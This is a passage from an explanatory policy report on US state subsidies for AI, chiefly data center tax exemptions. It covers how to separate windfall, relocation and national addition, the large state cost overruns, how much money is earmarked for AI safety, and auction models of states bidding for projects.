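# State subsidies for AI: whether they speed up AI, move it between regions, or pay for safety work

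## What states fund and how a subsidy's effect is measured

State subsidies for artificial intelligence (AI) are tax breaks, grants, loans and free services that US states use to attract AI companies, AI research, or the data centers AI runs on. Provinces and cities in other countries offer similar subsidies. These programs are subnational, meaning that a state, province, region or city decides on the subsidy and pays for it. Governors and legislators mostly defend the spending on the grounds that it brings jobs, investment and tax revenue. Some of the money goes to research on making AI safe or using it ethically. Economists have asked for decades whether subsidies like these create new economic activity, or mostly move projects from one state to another and reward companies for what they had already planned. Researchers have evaluated few AI programs so far, so most of the evidence comes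 from older subsidies for car plants, corporate research and technology clusters.

### Four kinds of program

A data center exemption is a state law that frees servers and other data center equipment from sales tax. JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, counted 34 states with one in 2024. Virginia has had a statewide exemption since 2010, and it is by far the state's largest economic development incentive. To qualify, a company must invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage, with lower thresholds in distressed areas. It can then buy servers, cabling, cooling systems and generators tax-free. JLARC estimated that this initially saves about $9 million to $15.5 million on a typical modern building of 250,000 square feet, which costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip. Companies save again roughly every five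 years, when they replace the computers.

Forty states subsidize data centers in some form, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), a review by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants the subsidies repealed. Eight states passed limits in their 2026 sessions, and only Maine repealed its subsidies entirely. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026) rejects the word "subsidy" and presents the exemptions as ordinary sales tax treatment of business equipment. An exemption is a subsidy if the sales tax is meant to cover every purchase, but a correction if the tax is meant to cover only household consumption. Either way, the state collects less from the data centers that claim it, and one can still ask whether the lower tax bill changed where they were built.

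Officials have more discretion when they negotiate a package with a single company, because they pick the company and bargain over terms. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, break down the package that brought a Volkswagen plant to Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2008. Of the $558 million total, $200 million was state tax credits spread over 20 years and another $200 million was local property tax relief over 30 years. The rest was land ($81 million), roads ($43 million), worker training ($30 million) and rail upgrades ($3.5 million). Volkswagen promised 2,000 jobs. Unlike a general tax cut, a package can target a company that might really go elsewhere, and the state can write hiring and investment promises into the contract. But officials have to guess which companies those are, often out of public view, and Slattery and Zidar cite an investigation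 in New Jersey that found lobbying and corruption had inflated the deals. In AI, the nearest equivalents are agreements over data centers, such as the one under which Amazon's cloud division is to invest $35 billion at new Virginia sites by 2040. Deals and exemptions can overlap. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a study of Georgia's exemption that also surveys other southeastern states, note that Virginia grants its exemption through a separate memorandum of understanding for each project.

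Research funding takes several forms. A grant pays for a particular project, a loan must be repaid, and a tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a fraction of what it spends on research. States can also endow professorships, which fund a post rather than a project. The newest form is public compute, which is AI computing paid for largely by government or donors and shared among researchers who could not afford it alone. Research funding can also be used to attract companies. Slattery and Zidar quote a 1999 report that described California's research credit as a way to reach the particular firms the state wanted, despite its reputation for high taxes.

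A cluster program is a subsidy meant to strengthen a group of related firms and research bodies in one place, for instance by funding shared laboratories, training or an organization that connects them. The idea is that firms near one another share workers, suppliers and knowledge, so each new arrival makes the place more attractive to the next. Northern Virginia's data centers grew somewhat like this. JLARC traces them to early data processing firms that wanted to be near federal customers, then to an internet exchange point in the 1990s, then to cheap power, fiber and a pool of specialized builders. The tax exemption came after most of that, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth it caused. Cluster programs elsewhere have to compete with places that started earlier. Brookings' *Building AI cities* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on 29 disruptive technologies,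 in which jobs stayed highly concentrated and the pioneer locations kept their advantage for a long time.

### Developing, hosting and using AI

A governor who promises to make a state "a leader in AI" may mean that people there will develop AI models, that the state will host the computers the models run on, or that its businesses and public services will use AI. All three are forms of regional AI capability, but they are distributed differently across regions.

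The San Francisco Bay Area is the obvious example of a place that develops AI. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) sorted 195 metropolitan areas by talent, innovation and adoption, and put only San Francisco and San Jose in its top tier. The Bay Area had 13 percent of all AI-related job postings. Northern Virginia is the obvious example of a place that hosts AI. In 2024 it had 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, more than twice as much as the next largest market, Beijing. Much of that capacity serves ordinary cloud services, so it is an upper bound on AI hosting. The 79 metropolitan areas that Brookings calls "nascent adopters" are examples of places that use AI. They tend to lag on talent and innovation but show notable adoption.

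A region can lead in developing, hosting or using AI and lack the other two because each needs different things. Developing models takes scarce researchers, who gather where other researchers are. Hosting takes land, high-voltage power lines and fiber, but very few people. Operators told JLARC that a 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers. The computers mostly come from outside the state, and the engineers don't need to be near them because training a large language model is not sensitive to small delays in moving data. California has relatively few data centers for a state that contains Silicon Valley, and it has no data center exemption. Using AI may take little more than a subscription and staff who know how to use it.

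A state that exempts servers from sales tax is subsidizing hosting, which may or may not attract AI developers. JLARC argues that data centers attract related technology businesses and help create a trained IT workforce. That seems plausible, but a region could have plenty of people who keep servers running and almost none who design AI models.

### Addition, relocation and safety work

Judging a subsidy's effect requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the subsidy. National addition is activity that would not have happened anywhere in the country without the subsidy. Relocation is activity that the subsidy moved from another region, with no gain for the country as a whole. Subsidies may also fund safety and ethics work, such as research on how to test AI systems for dangerous behavior.

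A single program can count both as safety funding and as addition or relocation, because the first depends on what the money pays for and the others on whether the subsidy changed anything. Suppose a state endows a professorship in AI safety. If the university hires someone who would otherwise have left research, the country gains a safety researcher. If it recruits a professor from the next state, the same research moves from one state to another. A data center that nobody would have built elsewhere counts fully as national addition, even though the subsidy pays for no safety work. Georgia, for example, sets minimums for its data centers' investment, jobs and wages, none of which concerns what the computers do.

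Simple accounting separates the investment a subsidy adds from the investment it relocates. Let I be the subsidized investment and b, the but-for share, be the fraction of I that would not have come to the state without the subsidy. Of that part, a share d would otherwise have gone to another state. Suppose, for illustration, that I = $10 billion, b = 0.3 and d = 0.9. Then $7 billion would have come to the state anyway, $2.7 billion would have gone to another state, and $0.3 billion would not have been invested in any state without the subsidy.

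| Part of the investment | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall (would have come anyway) | (1 − b)I | $7 billion |
| Relocation (would have gone to another state) | bdI | $2.7 billion |
| National addition (would have happened nowhere in the country) | b(1 − d)I | $0.3 billion |

In this example, the state gains $3 billion of investment (bI), and the country gains a tenth of that, $300 million. If the subsidy is 5 percent of total investment, or $500 million, then a windfall of $350 million goes to companies that would have come anyway. The state pays about 17 cents for each dollar of investment it attracts, but the public pays $1.67 for each dollar added nationally. If d were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the state would still gain $3 billion, but the country would gain $1.5 billion, five times as much as before.

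A subsidy can lead a company to build sooner or bigger without deciding the whole project. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why It's Important to Estimate How Incentives Influence Business Decisions* (2020) reports consultant Ellen Harpel's warning against treating "but for" as all or nothing, because incentives usually have some influence but are rarely the sole deciding factor. So b is better read as a share of dollars than as a count of companies that changed their minds. Investment that would otherwise have gone abroad counts as a national addition, though the world as a whole may have gained nothing. The value of b also depends on what other states do, since an exemption may decide a project when neighboring states offer one too but matter much less when none do.

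A subsidy's national benefit also depends on more than how much activity it adds nationwide. The Upjohn Institute's *Smart targeting of jobs at distressed places offers cost-effective, lasting effects* summarizes work by the economist Timothy Bartik, who finds that jobs aimed at distressed places can help the national economy as well as the state's. On that view, a project's location can matter a good deal even if the subsidy did not create the project.

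### Crowding-out and mission drift

Crowding-out occurs when subsidy money displaces something else. In one of its three forms, the subsidy can displace private money, as when a company accepts a grant for research it was already going to fund and spends its own budget elsewhere. For research grants, this is nearly the same as a windfall.

The subsidy may also displace other public spending. Slattery and Zidar point out that if the new activity does not bring in enough tax to cover the incentive, the state has to raise other taxes or cut services. They give the example of Kansas, where business income tax cuts reduced revenue by $700 million and led to underfunded schools, higher sales taxes and less spending on infrastructure. Those cuts were broad rather than targeted, but lost revenue affects the budget in the same way.

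Finally, the subsidy may only raise the price of scarce inputs. A new plant can push up local wages and land prices for everyone else. In AI the scarce inputs are researchers, specialized chips and, increasingly, electricity. Justice and Shepherd report that Georgia Power may need up to 10,000 megawatts of new generating capacity in the coming years, about 80 percent of it for data centers. This form of crowding-out makes a subsidy's effect harder to measure. If a subsidized data center takes the last available grid connection and another company cancels its project as a result, the subsidized project appears to add to the national total even though that total hasn't changed.

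Mission drift is a program's gradual move from its stated public purpose to another purpose, here a commercial one. For example, a state might buy computers for university researchers, find that it cannot cover the power bill, and start renting time to companies, until they use most of the computing time. Each decision along the way could be reasonable. A program's founding documents are therefore weak evidence of what it funds five years later, which matters most for programs that promise safety or public-interest work.

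### Why b needs a comparison group and d goes missing

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the subsidy, so b has to be estimated by comparison. Slattery and Zidar explain that comparing a place before and after a subsidy is misleading because governments may offer more generous incentives when the local economy is getting worse, or when a good year has left slack in the budget. In either case, the local economy was already changing. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group of similar places that did not get the subsidy. For company deals, one candidate is the runner-up location.

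Volkswagen chose Chattanooga, Tennessee, over the runner-up, Huntsville, Alabama, which is less than two hours' drive away. Alabama had offered at least $386 million. After the deal, employment in transportation equipment manufacturing rose from roughly 750 to nearly 3,500 in Chattanooga's county. In Huntsville it fell by about 3,500, probably because of the recession, and then recovered to about 1,000 below where it began. Relative to Huntsville, Chattanooga gained nearly 4,000 jobs. But Slattery and Zidar note that some of this gain may be double counting. If Volkswagen's choice drew workers or suppliers away from Huntsville, the comparison counts the jobs that moved as both a gain in Tennessee and a loss in Alabama.

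State evaluators have become much better at examining b, the share of subsidized activity that would not have happened in the state without the subsidy. Pearson, Wakefield and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US nonprofit, report that more than two-thirds of states now regularly evaluate their major incentives, whereas in 2012 none did so rigorously. Estimates of b still vary widely. Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 of them in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* and concluded that typical incentives sway the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them, and that many studies overestimate the share. For Georgia's data centers, Justice and Shepherd estimated 30 percent, while a 2022 evaluation had assumed 90 percent.

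These evaluators rarely estimate d, mainly because nobody asks them to. Georgia's legislature requires an estimate of each tax break's effect on the state economy, and a project drawn from Alabama adds as much to that economy as one that would otherwise not have existed anywhere. The standard terms also leave out projects taken from other states. The glossary in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Economic Development Incentives Evaluation Toolkit* defines displacement as activity that comes at the expense of other businesses "in the state". Its term for benefits that flow across the border, leakage, covers gains the paying state loses to its neighbors, not projects it takes from them.

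The other obstacle is a lack of data. Estimating b is already hard with the available records. Jim Landers, who used to oversee incentive evaluations for Indiana's legislature, told Pew's audience that statistical analysis is often impossible because the data are missing or insufficient. To estimate d, an evaluator would also need to know where each company would have gone instead. Companies have reasons to keep that secret, or to name an implausible second choice to get a better offer.

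In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson used data from many states between 1981 and 2004 to estimate how companies' research spending in one state responds to the cost of research there and in other states. A 1 percent fall in the in-state cost raised research in the state by about 2.5 percent in the long run, and a 1 percent fall in the cost in other states lowered it by about as much. Wilson concluded that "nearly all" of the in-state increase had come from other states, which puts d close to 1 in the accounting above.

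## Where the money goes: budgets and tax records

Splitting a subsidy into windfall, relocation and national addition requires first knowing its size. An agency can't spend more on grants than the legislature appropriates, but a data center exemption has no fixed size, so officials estimate how much tax the state did not collect, sometimes years later.

The table lists the main published figures for tax breaks. It leaves out most state spending on public compute, university AI institutes and startup support, because states fund these mostly through appropriations, which tax records don't include.

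| State | What the figure counts | One year | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | State sales tax | $1.3 billion (2026) | $3.3 billion (2028–29, projected) |
| Virginia | State and local sales tax, as operators report it | $1.94 billion (fiscal 2025) | $3.23 billion (fiscal 2024–25) |
| Georgia, two exemptions | State and local sales tax | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | – |
| Georgia, data center exemption alone | State sales tax | $625 million (2026, projected) | $3.9 billion (2026–30, projected) |
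| Ohio | State and local sales tax | $2.0 billion (2025) | – |
| Illinois | 6.25 percent of the investment companies promised | – | $667 million (34 projects, up to 20 years) |
| Indiana | Sales tax | – | $655 million (total to 2025) |
| Wisconsin | Sales tax on four planned projects | $269 million (after construction, projected) | $1.5 billion (during construction, projected) |
| North Carolina | Sales tax, governor's estimate | Up to $57 million | – |
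| Oregon | Property tax breaks for four companies | – | $616 million (2016–25) |

Every row in the table is a subsidy for hosting. The large exemptions don't require a company to run AI on its servers, so some of this money supports ordinary cloud services. The figures for Indiana, Wisconsin and Oregon come from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to pause new data center subsidies. AutoInformed, a car industry news site, reposted the group's findings in 2026.

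### Costs that outran the forecasts

Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, report that Texas's tax exemption for data centers cost the state between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2023, officials expected the exemption to cost $130 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost a little over $1 billion, according to EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston news site. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites a Texas Senate Finance Committee comparison of two-year budgets, in which the cost grows from $14.6 million in 2014–15 to a projected $3.3 billion in 2028–29. The Texas Comptroller's *Tax Exemptions & Tax Incidence Report* puts all exemptions from state taxes at $71.2 billion for fiscal 2025, and data centers account for less than 2 percent of that.

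Ohio's forecast was further off. The state's tax department expected to give up $136 million in 2025. It gave up almost $1.57 billion in state tax, and local governments lost another $446.3 million, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* puts the 2024 cost at about $555 million, four times what the department had predicted.

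Part of the explanation is the way Ohio wrote its contracts. A 2014 agreement gives Amazon a tax break at all its sites in the state for 40 years, in exchange for $1.1 billion of investment. Officials valued the tax break at $77 million. Amazon has since said it will invest $23 billion in Ohio by 2029, and the extra tax breaks needed no separate approval (Halbert and Smith, *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?*, Policy Matters Ohio and Good Jobs First). Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* counted 19 active agreements in Ohio, which officials valued at about $549 million in total at signing. The state gave up nearly three times that amount in 2025 alone.

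An exemption like Ohio's, which has no cap, costs more as companies buy more equipment, including replacements. A legislature that approved the exemption when data centers were modest buildings has in effect agreed to pay a fixed percentage of what companies spend on equipment during the AI boom.

Virginia's data center operators report their exempt purchases to the state's economic development agency, and the Virginia Department of Taxation publishes the total in its *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Neither agency checked the numbers independently. Operators valued the exemption at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, as their exempt purchases rose from $21.7 billion to $33.2 billion. The $1.94 billion includes tax that would have gone to local governments. Bloomberg Government's figure of $1.6 billion for the same year apparently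 covers only the state's share.

### Why the figures disagree

Published figures for Georgia range from $474 million to $2.5 billion because they cover different taxes, exemptions and months.

The lowest figure comes from Justice and Shepherd, who estimated that Georgia gave up $474.2 million through the data center exemption it created in 2018. The estimate covers only state tax. The audit office's summary gives it for fiscal 2025, but the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (2026) gives it for calendar 2025 and projects $625.1 million for calendar 2026 on the same basis.

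The highest figure appears in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). It covers fiscal 2026 and includes local tax and an older exemption for companies that buy at least $15 million of computer equipment in a year. Some of those companies may not run data centers. The governor's budget office had put the same total at about $327 million eight months earlier.

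Local tax accounts for a good part of the gap. In the fiscal note for Senate Bill 410, the local revenue at stake is about 87 percent of the state revenue. Adding local tax at that rate raises $625 million to roughly $1.17 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion or so presumably comes from the older exemption and from differences in forecasting method and in the months covered. Counting both exemptions makes sense because data centers could have switched from one to the other. According to the fiscal note, the bill would therefore have ended the data center exemption and also barred data centers from using the older one.

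Virginia's $1.94 billion includes local tax, so it is better compared with Georgia's full $2.5 billion. Texas reports only state tax, so its figure is better compared with the state portion of Georgia's total. AutoInformed puts the local portion at $1.1 billion, which leaves about $1.4 billion for the state, close to the Texas figure.

Illinois's published estimate of the cost of its data center tax breaks is closer to a minimum. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report* values the tax breaks for 34 projects at $666.6 million, which is 6.25 percent of the investment the companies promised. Companies make that investment within five years, but the exemption can last 20, so the estimate leaves out replacement servers bought later. Thirteen of the 34 projects promised exactly $250 million, the least the law allows, which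 suggests that companies promise only what they must and may spend much more.

There are other reasons to distrust the Illinois total. Bloomberg Government reports that the state's forgone revenue rose from $10 million to $370 million over the program's first four years. If $370 million is a yearly cost, two such years would exceed the department's lifetime estimate for all 34 projects. A yearly figure from the department could settle this, but *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports, citing Good Jobs First's research, that the department stopped publishing one in fiscal 2023. The department's total also fell from $983.2 million to $666.6 million between consecutive annual reports. *Here are the Illinois data centers on track for more than $650M* (Szalinski, 2026) traces much of the drop to a single data center in DeKalb and suggests that the earlier report contained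 an error. The department did not immediately explain the drop.

Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio together gave up between $5.1 billion and $7.8 billion in tax revenue in a recent year. The lower figure counts only state tax and, for Georgia, only the data center exemption. The higher figure adds Georgia's older exemption and local tax in Virginia, Georgia and Ohio. The total has clearly grown, though the years don't line up exactly. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (April 2025) reported a Good Jobs First estimate of about $3.1 billion for ten states, including these four.

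These are gross figures. They count the tax on every exempt purchase, including purchases that companies would otherwise have made in another state. The revenue a state lost is (1 − b) times the reported figure, where b is the but-for share, meaning the share of purchases that depended on the exemption. Virginia's development agency assumes that b is 0.9, which would reduce the $1.94 billion to $194 million. With the 0.3 that Justice and Shepherd estimated for Georgia, the loss would be $1.36 billion. Georgia's fiscal note estimates that repeal would bring the state $775 million in fiscal 2028 if every purchase continued, and $543 million if 30 percent of them disappeared.

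### States that publish nothing

Fourteen states with data center tax breaks don't disclose how much revenue they lose. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists them, citing research by Good Jobs First: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Good Jobs First argues that most of them are breaking the rules of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets accounting standards for state and local governments. The group wants governments to comply with the board's Statement 77 and disclose losses back to fiscal 2017, according to Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

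Figures exist for some states on the list. Indiana has since disclosed the $655 million in the table, and Amazon received more than 83 percent of the benefit in 2025. North Carolina's governor has cited a cost of up to $57 million a year, a figure Illinois officials repeat in their survey of competing states. Oklahoma's missing figure can't be for a sales tax exemption on servers, because NTU lists the state as taxing data center equipment at the full rate. However, Good Jobs First also counts property tax breaks. With 14 states unreported, any national total built from published figures is too low by an unknown amount.

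Totals also don't show who benefits. Virginia law forbids officials to publish anything that could identify a company, and Good Jobs First complains, according to the news site Forward Kentucky, that the public can't learn which firms gain or how much. Illinois names every company along with its promised investment and jobs. Ohio's development agency negotiates in private, and the deals become public when a state board votes on them, but companies may appear under unfamiliar names, as Meta did when it signed as Sidecat and Google as Montauk Innovations.

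The totals also don't show whether companies met their obligations. At a July hearing, the comptroller's office told senators that it had audited only 20 of the program's 138 data centers (Texas Tribune, 2026). Six of the 20 had breached the terms. At least four of those had not created the required jobs, one had not built enough floor space, and one reported that its power contract had fallen through. That is a high rate, but it could overstate the problem among the other 118 if auditors picked sites they already doubted.

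### Is an exemption a subsidy?

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU) would remove nearly every row from the table. Jared Walczak, writing for the group, argues that a sales tax should fall once, on the final consumer. If a state also taxes the equipment a company uses to make its product, the company passes some of that tax on in its prices and the customer pays tax on top of tax, which economists call pyramiding. Walczak gives the example of a grocery chain that relies on data centers for its tills, stock and deliveries. Even if a state exempts groceries from sales tax, some of the tax on the servers ends up in the price of food.

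Walczak's best evidence is how states treat factories. Forty-six states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Only New York and West Virginia automatically exempt equipment for every data center. Of the states that levy a sales tax, 39 treat data center equipment worse than factory equipment. In Texas, the manufacturing exemption is worth $11.5 billion a year, almost nine times the data center exemption, and Walczak says nobody objects to it. He explains the difference as a historical accident. Legal definitions of machinery did not cover servers, and when states fixed this, they presented the fix as an incentive with conditions.

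He also argues that the tax would be heavy. In a model he built for the Tax Foundation, a data center with $1 billion of capital investment and $33 million in yearly profit would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year. After that, it would pay an average of $9.7 million a year, or 29 percent of its profit, as it replaced equipment.

The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an advocacy group, argues that data center incentives almost always cause significant revenue losses, even where local property tax receipts go up. It notes that Indiana allows benefits for up to 50 years and that some of Wisconsin's have no time limit. Policy Matters Ohio, another critic, estimates that if Ohio had collected in 2025 the tax it waives on data center equipment and divided it as in its last budget, traditional public schools would have received about $374 million, or $262 per student. This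 assumes that companies would have bought just as much equipment in Ohio while paying the tax. A report for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation predicted that repealing the exemption would cut data center investment by about a third. In that case, the schools' share would be closer to $250 million.

Supporters of the exemptions reply that local governments make up the loss through property tax. In Virginia's model, state and local revenue together do exceed the loss, but the gain goes to counties and cities. The model credits the fiscal 2025 investments with $2.08 billion in local tax revenue over five years and $994 million in state revenue, compared with about $1.6 billion that the state gave up. The state treasury therefore loses money, even though the model credits the program with revenue from every participating company, including those that would have come anyway.

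The terms of the programs also weaken Walczak's account. A factory in Texas gets its exemption without promising anything, but a data center must invest at least $200 million and create at least 20 well-paid jobs, and its exemption expires. Georgia enacted its exemption to attract data centers. A state that offers a lower tax bill in exchange for jobs and investment is using the tax system to buy them, whatever an ideal sales tax would look like. Walczak also concedes that every real sales tax covers some business purchases, so exempting servers while taxing other companies' equipment can still favor data centers.

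Walczak makes the stronger argument about how to design a sales tax, because it is hard to explain why a state should tax a server but not a metal press. The cost figures are still meaningful, because they measure revenue the state would collect under its own general rules. Walczak also says that Virginia was losing data centers to North Carolina and other states before it adopted its exemption, which suggests that a lower tax bill can move a project, whether or not the exemption is called a subsidy.

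Sales tax exemptions account for every figure in the table except Oregon's, including the billions for Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio. Illinois also offers a tax credit for construction wages in poorer areas, but it had issued none by the end of 2025. Oregon has no sales tax, and its $616 million is property tax that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta did not have to pay, an average of about $62 million a year. Walczak's argument doesn't cover property tax breaks like these or the local deals that the table leaves out. In metropolitan Atlanta, for example, Justice and Shepherd found that a representative data center complex would owe $33.6 million in property tax and have $5.9 million of it waived.

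### Money for AI safety

Whether a program counts as paying for safety work depends on the definition, so this report uses three categories. Money is *earmarked* if the law, budget line or grant that releases it reserves it for AI safety, security testing or ethics. It is *possible* safety money if it pays for general research that might include such work. Everything else is *other*. A preamble that mentions safe or ethical AI does not make money earmarked, because a program can state that aim and spend nothing on it.

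By this rule, all the money in the table is *other*, and the exemptions earmark no money for safety. Their conditions concern buildings and payrolls. Texas sets minimums for floor space, investment, jobs and, for the largest projects, electricity supply. Ohio requires $100 million of investment over three years and a payroll of $1.5 million a year. Illinois goes furthest in attaching public purposes. A data center there must become carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate within two years, and its contractors must sign a labor agreement. Even in Illinois, a company would get the same tax break whether it used its servers to test its models for dangerous behavior or to place advertisements.

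That zero applies only to the exemptions. Any money earmarked for safety work would appear in separate records, such as appropriations acts, university budgets and grant awards. Most *possible* money would be there too. Shared computing for researchers, such as New York's Empire AI, counts as possible money unless the state reserves part of the funding or computing time for safety work.

Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio would together have to earmark between $51 million and $78 million a year for safety work to equal just 1 percent of the tax they give up for data centers. If, for illustration, they earmarked $20 million a year out of $200 million in total AI research spending, safety would receive 10 percent of the research money but less than half of 1 percent of the total including the exemptions.

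## Models of states bidding against each other

A state that ended its data center exemption alone would risk losing projects to neighbors that kept theirs. Economists model this rivalry as an auction in which the states bid and the company sells its choice of location. The models help explain why states keep paying subsidies and give some idea of who ends up with the money. They are less useful for judging whether the subsidies lead to more AI nationwide.

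### An auction for one project

Suppose a company is choosing between sites in states A and B. It would earn $20 million more in A, perhaps because power is cheaper there. Officials in A think the jobs and tax revenue are worth $100 million to their state, and officials in B put the value at $90 million. Each state knows what the other has offered and can raise its bid.

B will bid up to $90 million. Since the company earns $20 million more in A, A can match that with $70 million. A wins, pays $70 million and keeps $30 million of the value it expected. Without subsidies, the company would still have chosen A, and A would have kept the full $100 million.

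Now suppose B values the project at $130 million, perhaps because more of its residents are out of work. A bids no more than $100 million. With the extra $20 million in profit the company would earn there, A's offer is worth $120 million to the company. B wins by paying $120 million, and the project moves to the place that gains more from it.

| Change caused by bidding | B values the project at $90 million | B values the project at $130 million |
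|---|---|---|
| Location | Stays in A | Moves from A to B |
| State A | Loses $70 million | Loses $100 million |
| State B | No change | Gains $10 million |
| Company | Gains $70 million | Gains $100 million |
| All three together | No change | Gain $10 million |

The same rule produces both results. Each state's total is the value it puts on the project plus the extra profit the company would make there. The project goes to the state with the highest total, and the company gains an amount equal to the second-highest total. The winning state keeps only the difference between the two totals, so states that value a project about equally bid away nearly everything they would have gained.

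The example also shows that the but-for share depends on what an evaluator assumes about other states' subsidies. When B values the project at $90 million, the firm would choose A if neither state bid, but B could win the project for just over $20 million if only A refused to bid. An evaluator could therefore correctly call A's subsidy decisive by holding B's offer fixed, or pure windfall by removing all subsidies.

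### Two readings of the same auction

Critics see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose B also has a project, which mirrors A's. B values it at $100 million, A values it at $90 million, and the company earns $20 million more in B. If neither state bids, each gets its home project for nothing and gains $100 million. If both bid, each keeps its home project but pays $70 million for it, which leaves a gain of $30 million. If only B bids, it keeps its own project for nothing and wins A's for $20 million, gaining $170 million in total, while A gains nothing. Each state gains more by bidding whatever the other does, so both bid, and each ends up $70 million worse off than under a truce.

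Truces are hard to arrange for that reason. Slattery (2022), in a draft of *Bidding for Firms*, recounts how United Airlines negotiated over a new maintenance facility in a hotel in the early 1990s, where cities and states came to make their offers. Jim Edgar, then governor of Illinois, called for a truce, but not all states joined. Edgar later compared being the only state to refuse to bid to "unilaterally disarming." Kansas and Missouri did agree in 2019 to stop using discretionary tax breaks to lure companies across their state line, but only in the Kansas City area.

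Defenders of bidding point to the case in which B values the project at $130 million. They argue that a company choosing a site looks at its own profit and ignores what the jobs are worth to the people who would get them. A subsidy lets a place with high unemployment offer the company money for that value, so the project goes where it does the most good overall. Economists have made versions of this argument since at least 1989, when Dan Black and William Hoyt modeled the bidding as an auction.

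Which reading is closer to the truth depends on how often bidding changes a project's location, how much more the winning place gains, and whether a governor's bid is a good measure of what residents would gain.

### What Slattery finds in 15 years of deals

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) estimates an auction model on about 400 subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. Such studies are hard because nobody records how much each state would have been willing to pay.

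In an auction of this kind, the winning subsidy is just large enough that the company's profit plus subsidy matches what it would get from the runner-up. Suppose Alabama wins a car plant for $100 million and Ohio wins an identical one for $140 million, with South Carolina the runner-up both times. If the two winners differ only in that Alabama has a right-to-work law, which limits unions' power to require dues, the law is worth $40 million to car makers. By repeating this comparison across hundreds of deals, Slattery estimated the profit a company would make in each place. Slattery then used the total of profit and subsidy available from each runner-up, along with the number of bidders, to infer how much states valued the projects and to simulate where the companies would have gone if no state had offered a subsidy.

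*Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's Microeconomic Insights summary of the published paper, reports that without subsidies about half of the companies would have chosen a different location, and total welfare (company profits plus the value to states) would have been about 4 percent lower. Bartik thinks typical incentives sway only 2 to 25 percent of companies, but Slattery's sample contains only large deals that several places competed for. So bidding does send some projects to places that value them more, as its defenders argue, but the gain is small.

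The companies take the gain from this bidding. Across the sample, states paid about $40 billion and got projects worth about $13 billion more to them, or about three dollars for each dollar gained. States as a group would therefore be better off under a ban on subsidies, but some would not agree to one. Many in the Midwest and South would lose most of the companies they had attracted, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain some. Texas and Virginia are also among the states that give up the most revenue to data centers. If the result carried over to data centers, those two states would be paying heavily for projects they would mostly win anyway. It may not carry over, because more than half of Slattery's deals were for factories and only 27 were in information services.

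The size of the gain from bidding is much less certain than who gets it. Slattery's *Bidding for Firms* put the gain at 30 percent in one draft, 3.2 percent in the 2022 draft, and 4.3 percent in the published paper. In all three, companies take most or all of the benefit.

Several assumptions drive these results:

- Each state knows exactly what a project is worth to it. Bidding then can't lower total welfare, so the model could never have shown a loss. In the 2022 draft, the gain disappears if every state overestimates a project's value by just 6 percent. Slattery offers this as a thought experiment and has no systematic evidence that states do overestimate.
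- A state's bid reflects its residents' benefit. Slattery found that governors who could run again were willing to pay more for a factory than governors barred by term limits, which suggests that some of the measured value is value to the governor.
- Competing for subsidies costs nothing. Companies hire consultants to run the search, and even a conservative estimate of their fees cuts the gain from 4.3 percent to 1.2 percent.
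- Every project goes ahead somewhere in the United States, at the same size. Slattery left out deals in which the runner-up was abroad and those in which the company threatened simply not to build.

Good Jobs First, a watchdog group, reads the paper as support for its own view, since the gains are very low and small errors by states can wipe them out. That is a fair summary of the numbers, but judging the money wasted also depends on how one weighs company profit against benefit to a state. Slattery counts a dollar of each equally. Someone who thinks a dollar for schools is worth more than a dollar for shareholders should judge the bidding more harshly than the 4 percent figure suggests.

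### How far states gain at each other's expense

Any company that meets the terms of a data center exemption can claim it, so the exemption isn't quite a bid. Ferrari and Ossa (2023), in *A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S*, model subsidies that are closer to such an exemption than to a bid. Each of the 48 states in their model taxes local workers to pay a fixed percentage of the costs of every manufacturer within its borders.

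States gain from this because of trade costs. When factories move to Illinois from other states, people in Illinois buy more goods without paying to ship them from far away. Factories there also get cheaper parts, which attracts more factories. Most of Illinois's neighbors gain too, because they trade a lot with Illinois, and the losses fall on states farther away.

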